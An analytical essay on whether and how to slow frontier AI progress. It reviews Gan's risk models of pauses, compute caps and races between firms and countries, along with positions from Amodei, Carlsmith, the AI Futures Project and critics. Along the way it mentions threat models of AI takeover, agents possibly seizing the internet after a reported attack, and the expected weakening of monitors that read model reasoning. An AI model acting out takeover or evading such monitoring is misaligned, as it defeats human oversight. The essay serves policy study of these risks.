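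The cap alone guarantees little safety. Companies whose hazard stayed at the cap for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The risk is only 8 percent because the hazard stays far below the cap for most of takeoff.

### How much of the result is an assumption?

Gan had no measurement of how much danger safety research removes, so he treated the safety-case regime as a one-year pause at the start of takeoff, with the usual safety research and no growth in computing power. He then set the productivity of safety research at 8.3 percent, the value at which such a pause cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Because the productivity was chosen to produce that cut, we can't use the model to learn whether a year's delay would reduce the risk that much. The further fall to 15 percent comes from another assumption, that moving capability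 research's computing power to safety makes researchers learn 2.16 times as fast.

A year's pause is also a questionable stand-in for the regime. The AI Futures Project expects a cap on risk to encourage companies to use safer kinds of AI even if these are ten times less efficient. If part of the fall to 40 percent comes from safer designs, the extra months account for less of it than Gan assumes.

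The table shows the results of Gan's equations if a plain one-year pause leaves a risk above 40 percent and the full-speed risk stays at 75 percent.

| Assumed risk after a plain one-year pause | Later hazard that safety research removes each month | Risk if capability research's computing power also moves to safety |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.3% | 15% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 26% |
| 60% | 3.6% | 43% |
| 70% | 1.3% | 63% |

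More recent posts on the project's blog suggest that the lower rows are closer to its forecasters' views. Larsen and Dean (2026) write in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that delaying the intelligence explosion by a year is "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover". Their proposed limits would start in January 2027, so some of that delay might come before takeoff, when it would be less useful. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research.

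The 40 percent may be too hopeful. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Westover expects companies would carry on dangerously with the assessors' approval.

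The finding that a pause helps is much more robust than the estimate of how much it helps, at least for an early pause. If the risk at full speed is 75 percent, a month's delay at the start helps as long as safety research removes more than about 0.17 percent of later hazard per month, which is a fiftieth of the fitted rate.

But the threshold is this low only because Gan assumes that AI is almost harmless when takeoff begins. If the state hazard were spread evenly over the 18 months, research would have to remove about 2.8 percent a month. Amodei fears that a group of agents could take over the entire internet within a year of the Hugging Face attack, which is a reason to doubt that the first months would be so safe.

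### Weak research, fading knowledge and later danger

In the model, most ways of slowing down add risk if safety research achieves nothing. One rule proposed by the AI Futures Project reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. Gan's version, which leaves 7.7 percent for capability research, raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another rule, which makes companies do their research with older AI models, raises it by 16.8 points because most of the delay comes late in takeoff, when each month is most dangerous.

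A year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. Computing power builds up during the pause, so the company then moves through the dangerous levels faster. Critics of pauses fear this overhang, but it reduces risk here because Gan assumes that going through a level twice as fast doesn't increase the total step hazard. If faster progress makes each step more dangerous, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow, the overhang could add risk instead.

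A cap on monthly hazard has a different problem when research is less productive. The company has to wait until it knows enough to continue, so it falls 25 months behind its full-speed path at half the fitted productivity and 52 months behind at a quarter. At half productivity, the cap raises total risk by 6.6 points because the company spends so long with AI that is already dangerous.

Poor transfer of knowledge makes an early pause less useful but not harmful. If half of what researchers learn at the start is lost by the end of takeoff, the one-year pause leaves a risk of about 31 percent instead of 15 percent. The policy that kept both of the regulator's promises would then need safety research to be more productive than the fitted figure.

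Gan tested several rules on ten versions of the model, which differed in how productive safety research is, how well its results last and whether danger continues after takeoff. A one-year pause near the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety, lowered the risk in every version, by 21 to 68 points. The monthly cap's effect ranged from lowering the risk by 74 points to raising it by 24.

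The finding that delay becomes harmful near month 16 is less reliable. It depends on the assumption that the danger ends with takeoff, which might hold if, for instance, TED-AI is still under control and helps align its successors. If the danger continues after takeoff, more risk remains at every point, so a late delay can reduce more of it.

A pause at month 17 that moves computing power from capability research to safety adds risk in the basic model. But by Gan's equations, the same pause lowers risk if the chance of catastrophe after takeoff would otherwise be above about 28 percent and safety knowledge reduces that danger too. The month-16 limit therefore deserves little weight from anyone who thinks superintelligence is the most dangerous stage.

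When Gan doubled the full-speed takeoff to 36 months, only one of the main comparisons changed direction. But if half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to pause moves from month 2 to month 21.

### Rival companies

The company in the basic model obeys the regulator. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) replaces it with three companies that compete for a commercial prize. A company that speeds up improves its own chance of winning but counts only part of the danger it adds for everyone.

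These three companies finish takeoff in 18 months. If a rule made them all move at the same pace, the pace best for the three together would take 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4.1 percent. If only one company held back, the risk would fall much less, because its rivals would slow down less than it did.

If all three have to spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety but keep racing, the risk falls only to about 54 percent. Gan also argues that the voluntary safety standards of September 2026 won't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from going faster.

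If companies published every discovery immediately, they would also slow to the joint pace, since none could get ahead. In practice, they publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

The comparison between 18 and 69 months also depends on the strength of the rivalry, which Gan set so that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research. If a plain one-year pause would leave the risk above about 49 percent, no strength of rivalry produces that behaviour, so the racing model doesn't cover the lower three rows of the table on safety productivity.

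A takeoff of 69 months is more than four years longer than one at full speed, but a rival country could catch up with a halted leader in only about a year. So a single country probably could not get the risk down to 4.1 percent this way unless its rivals slowed down too.

### Rival countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind the leader. At first, about four fifths of its progress comes from learning what the leader has done. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it needs a year to close a six-month gap. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

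If the follower keeps racing, slowing the leader can harm the world even when it makes the leader's own AI safer. In Gan's scenario, the monthly cap and the rule about using older models both have this effect, because they slow the leader late in takeoff and let the follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. Minimum shares for customers and safety research avoid this problem by spreading the delay more evenly.

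The leader may have more time than these papers assume. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main US advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than being a few months ahead in research. With more computing power, the US can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. This should matter more as AI takes over research, so the US might be able to slow down and still keep its lead.

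Two countries could also agree to pause together, but then each has to be able to catch the other cheating in time to respond. In the model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed research would reach the frontier faster each month. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. Gan calculates how long the agreement is worth its monitoring costs to both sides:

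| Terms of the agreement | Both countries gain from it until |
|---|---|
| Basic example | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It isn't worthwhile even at the start |

These dates depend on guesses about how much each country values its position and what monitoring would cost. But they are all well short of the five-year pause (2035 to 2040) in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. An agreement that also stopped the growth of computing power should last longer, because that growth shortens the time to respond.

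### If the danger is lower

Many other estimates are far below 75 percent. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 gave a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

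These figures don't all measure the same thing. People could lose control of AI without going extinct, so the chance of extinction should be lower than the chance of takeover. The 75 percent figure also applies only if takeoff happens and nobody slows it down, while a forecast for the whole century includes futures in which takeoff never happens or people handle it carefully.

Scaling all the hazards down together doesn't change the conditions under which delay lowers the total risk, as in the toy model, but it does change by how much. By Gan's equations, the one-year pause that cuts a 75 percent risk to 15 percent would cut a 25 percent risk to about 3 percent, and a 10 percent risk to about 1 percent. The reduction shrinks from 60 percentage points to 22 and then 9, while customers still wait a year longer for every improvement.

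That calculation also assumes that safety research removes the same fraction of the danger in each case. Someone may put the risk at 10 percent because they already expect companies to fix most problems. The remaining problems might then be the hardest to find, and an extra year of research could remove a much smaller fraction of the danger.

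## Should AI progress be slowed, and at what stage?

Slowing AI down can go wrong even if a slower takeoff is safer. Rivals may catch up with whoever holds back, some developers may evade the rules, and progress may jump when a halt ends and developers start using everything they have saved up. In March 2026 Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, considered which kinds of restraint could work despite these problems. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would slow AI by several years, but he is much less sure what would help in ours.

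In that ideal world, delay mainly postpones the benefits of safe AI. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if a safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects at least the first few years of delay to do that easily. Bostrom's model supports less delay, partly because it assumes a death rate of 2.5 percent. But Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake to demand something like a formal proof of safety before work resumes, because the other dangers continue in the meantime.

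### Slowing alone or together

A company that is ahead can slow down alone and work on safety until its rivals catch up. This delay can last only as long as its lead, and racing to build that lead brings dangerous AI closer. A company can also drop out of the race, but its rivals will continue.

Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about national regulation, which can slow every company in a country at once. Aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any, and manufacturers keep their trade secrets and go on competing. An AI regulator could work the same way.

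Countries have no neutral regulator above them. International inspectors might need to see how an American system works to judge whether it is safe, and the US would worry that some inspectors would pass what they learned to China. A secret Chinese project could then use the information to advance faster. Countries could avoid this problem by banning further progress, but then they would have no agreed way to restart.

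Carlsmith gives an example in which a country can do better by holding back if its rival does too. The race between countries is often described instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither races. If the rival is going to race, your country should race too. If the rival holds back, racing gives your country a 50 percent chance of a world it leads, while holding back gives it a 90 percent chance of a world that neither side dominates. Holding back is better if the shared world is worth at least 56 percent as much to your country as the one it would lead.

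The answer changes if the danger is smaller. With a 10 percent risk from rushing and 2 percent from holding back, the shared world has to be worth at least 92 percent as much as winning the race for holding back to be the better choice. So two governments with the same ambitions can disagree about slowing down just because one thinks the danger is smaller. A country that assumes its rival will race also has a reason to race itself.

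Any agreement also has to deal with improvements in AI methods. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a rogue project with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Governments can count chips and data centres, but finding every group that works on better methods would take a frightening amount of surveillance. Carlsmith therefore thinks a large coalition could probably hold back dangerous AI for a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

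Carlsmith also worries that restraint could do harm even when it works. A body strong enough to stop every country from building advanced AI might abuse that power, and a slowdown that binds only democracies could help authoritarian governments gain a permanent advantage. He adds that a badly designed attempt at restraint could provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer.

### Who wants what, and why

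In the passage the AI Futures Project quotes from the July 2026 open letter, employees of frontier AI companies asked for the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI progress, not for an immediate slowdown. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can sign such a letter, as long as they think someone may need to slow progress later.

Amodei goes further and wants AI progress to slow down now. In September he proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside every frontier company, limits on the pace of progress within democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google's AI work also backed a coordinated slowdown that month.

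*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would add risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. An agency could lengthen the wait.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects it to bring enormous benefits, and thinks the right choices can make its risks very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

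Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while setting an example that it hopes will make other companies safer. Mowshowitz argues that this strategy also encourages those companies to race, and that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low.

The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious. Lifland says the US should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, the US should resume as slowly as it can without losing. The project disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety work will take. If a year or two is enough, the US might be able to manage it alone. If the work takes many years, as the project expects, no American lead is long enough, and China has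 to slow down too.

The mathematician Olle Häggström wants companies to stop even if no competitor joins them, and he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 km/h, but changed that figure to 85 after reading the November essay.

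Supporters of this position call it "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued against it in the autumn, though he still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. If a pause fails, Alexander wants the more careful companies to build a lead and use it to work on safety. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist race, since both sides speed up because they think they are the good guys.

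In *Three Points on AI Safety*, Decker (2026) sides with Alexander. He thinks leading companies can afford expensive precautions only because they are ahead, so if they paused, less careful companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. The Hugging Face attack makes it harder to assume those years will be safe, though it doesn't refute his forecast.

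A middle position answers part of Decker's objection. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. If the attempt failed, the company would lose some of its lead but could still compete. Irving thinks a company may find this easier than promising to pause if others do, because it wouldn't have to judge whether its rivals had really agreed.

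### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested a common limit on models themselves. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes comparing progress across companies using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that on average narrows the next piece of text down to two equally likely options has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

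Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and he expects more of them soon. He also expects current methods for monitoring models, such as reading their written reasoning, to keep getting worse. He therefore wants companies to agree not to go below a certain perplexity (lower perplexity means better prediction) until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for those methods.

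Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that comparing companies needs some care because Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's. If two models have the same total surprise on a passage, one that splits it into 180 pieces will look better per piece than one that splits it into 130. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for by measuring surprise per word.

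The training that comes after a model has learned to predict text is harder to deal with. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's perplexity figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are similar, though the models are almost three years apart. Nearly all the improvement came from later training, including training that taught models to reason. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed almost all of that improvement.

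Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives no chance to words that do occur. Auditors would easily notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be worth having, mostly because companies could add to it once they had agreed on something.

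### Those who oppose slowing down

President Trump dismissed the idea the day after the technology executives endorsed it. He said critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, Wall Street Journal). He also said that the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*).

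On that view, the danger from AI itself is small and losing to China is the main thing to avoid. If both judgments are right, slowing down makes little sense. Even so, the administration later agreed on voluntary safety standards with the companies, and Amodei credits it with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Other governments were also unenthusiastic. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that European governments said halting AI wasn't an option, and that Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy of containment, although Trump thought it would help China.

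Congress may become more receptive when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders want an AI bill, though the White House may resist it.

### How much time would each measure buy?

Most of the published estimates come from the AI Futures Project, which wants a much larger slowdown than Amodei does. The first three rows of the table give medians from its forecasting model, and the last gives a rough estimate by Larsen and Dean.

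| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait before using new models for AI research | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to AI that matches top experts at almost everything |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it lasts throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
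| 15 percent cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

These figures are very uncertain, and the first row is based on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The delay would be shorter if companies had to wait only after big improvements.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so this is not independent confirmation. They explain that the delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström was therefore generous to Anthropic when he assumed that all progress would stop for 14 days in each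 of six generations, or 84 days in total.

The six-week training delay achieves even less because research on better methods continues. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), nevertheless calls it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be right, since six weeks may seriously hurt one company's position in the race but hardly change when someone builds dangerous AI.

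In September, Amodei hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two. A wait of 60 to 90 days is much shorter, though an agency could extend it. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, suggests starting the wait only when the company releases the model to the public, which would lengthen the total delay by however long the company kept the model to itself. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), Patel thinks that a company that doesn't trust a model with the public certainly shouldn't trust it to build its successor.

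Only the cap on computing power comes close to Amodei's goal. Larsen and Dean propose that companies record every job that runs on their chips, label each one as capability research or not, and publish the totals after an outside audit. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capability research. If research speed depends on the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, capping that share at 15 percent would slow the company's research by about half.

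People would argue over which research falls under the cap. Larsen and Dean would include anything that improves capability at all, which would cover some safety research. They admit they have no crisp definition and aren't very confident in any detail of the plan.

Each of these measures also creates an overhang. A limit on perplexity lets companies save up better methods, a cap on computing power leaves them with chips that they could quickly move back to capability research, and a waiting period leaves stronger models unused. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang matters only if the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

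### Would slowing down let China win?

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and the AI Futures Project puts the lead at 4 to 8 months. A one-year American delay would use up the whole lead, unless China also slowed down because it had weaker American models to copy.

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, relies on the ninefold US advantage in computing power rather than the lead in months. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American company could slow down to the Chinese company's speed and still have most of its chips free for safety, security and customers.

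Parrack's figures also show roughly how low a cap could be set before the American company lost its advantage in research speed. If the Chinese company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capability research, the American one can match its speed with about 18 percent of its own. Larsen and Dean's proposed 15 percent cap would therefore leave the American company slightly slower, although it would start with better models.

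The US would still be able to run far more AI than China. If China put half its computing power into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much left over for businesses, the military and defence against cyberattacks. Parrack adds that a steadier pace might not be slower, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. Slower progress would also leave time to protect American models from theft, and the lead isn't worth much if they can be stolen.

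One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its computing power when American companies can't. A company with a third of all American computing power would still have three times as much as the whole of China, but a company with a ninth would have no advantage. Parrack's argument therefore depends on both how much computing power America has and how concentrated it is.

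Export controls on chips might fail, which would shrink the ninefold advantage. This risk matters more for a slowdown of several years than for one of a few months, because China would have longer to buy or make chips. Amodei wants to keep the controls even while negotiating with China.

The US could also lose its lead by accident, perhaps because it misjudged Chinese progress. At the rate of improvement that Carlsmith cites, if the leader stopped completely, a country with a ninth of its computing power could catch up in about 25 months through better methods alone. AI-assisted research or stolen secrets could shorten that time. A slowdown therefore needs good intelligence about China and a way to speed up again.

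Parrack makes a good case that the US has room to slow down for a while. The case is weaker for a slowdown lasting the many years that the AI Futures Project thinks safety requires, which is why the project wants a deal. Carlsmith warns people who worry about AI safety not to dismiss the China problem, because permanent authoritarian rule would also be a disaster.

### Now or closer to the danger?

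Some people would save most of the delay for later. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that a simple pause doesn't maximize the time people have at the critical levels of capability, and prefers layered limits, adjusted as AI advances, on computing power for AI research. Like Carlsmith's window, this works only if people can tell when the critical levels are close.

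Waiting is risky if governments might lose the ability to act. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines developments that could make AI harder for governments to restrain. For example, if training became cheaper, a dangerous project would need fewer chips and be harder to find. Gan's results also favour starting early, since in his model an early pause wastes little and one in the last few weeks can add risk.

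Carlsmith would rather have rules that require developers, at each new level of capability, to meet a standard they can realistically meet before going further. Under such rules, nobody has to pick the one right moment to stop. He thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause in which researchers solve alignment, followed by a return to full speed.

Governments and companies can start preparing before that argument is settled. Governments could set up audits of computing power and talks with China now, and companies could practise waiting periods. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day experiment partly as practice. These steps are useful whether people later decide to slow down a little, stop or carry on, but they don't replace a slowdown if dangerous AI is only a year away.

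The table shows which policy each belief favours, but these beliefs can conflict. For example, someone who thinks that safety needs many years and that China is six months behind can't expect American rules alone to provide enough time.

| Question | Belief | Policy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| How productive is safety research? | A year or two would remove most of the danger | A national slowdown soon, with computing power moved to safety |
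| | It works, but needs many years | An early pause, followed by an international agreement |
| | It achieves almost nothing with today's methods | A stop before takeoff, because a longer takeoff mostly adds exposure |
| Do dangers grow smoothly? | Yes, and tests reveal them in time | Limits at each level of capability, which developers can pass by meeting a safety standard |
| | No, they may appear suddenly or stay hidden | A stop well short of the suspected threshold, even if models pass their tests |
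| How far behind is the rival? | A few months, and it will race whatever happens | A slowdown shorter than the lead, with chip controls and better security |
| | Far behind, or willing to slow down too | A longer slowdown, with inspections if both sides take part |
| How large is the overhang? | Large, and quick to use | Limits on chips and new methods as well as on training, lifted gradually |
| | Small, or slow to use | Even a temporary halt can help |
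| How large is the danger from AI itself? | Much smaller than the danger of losing the race | No deliberate slowdown |
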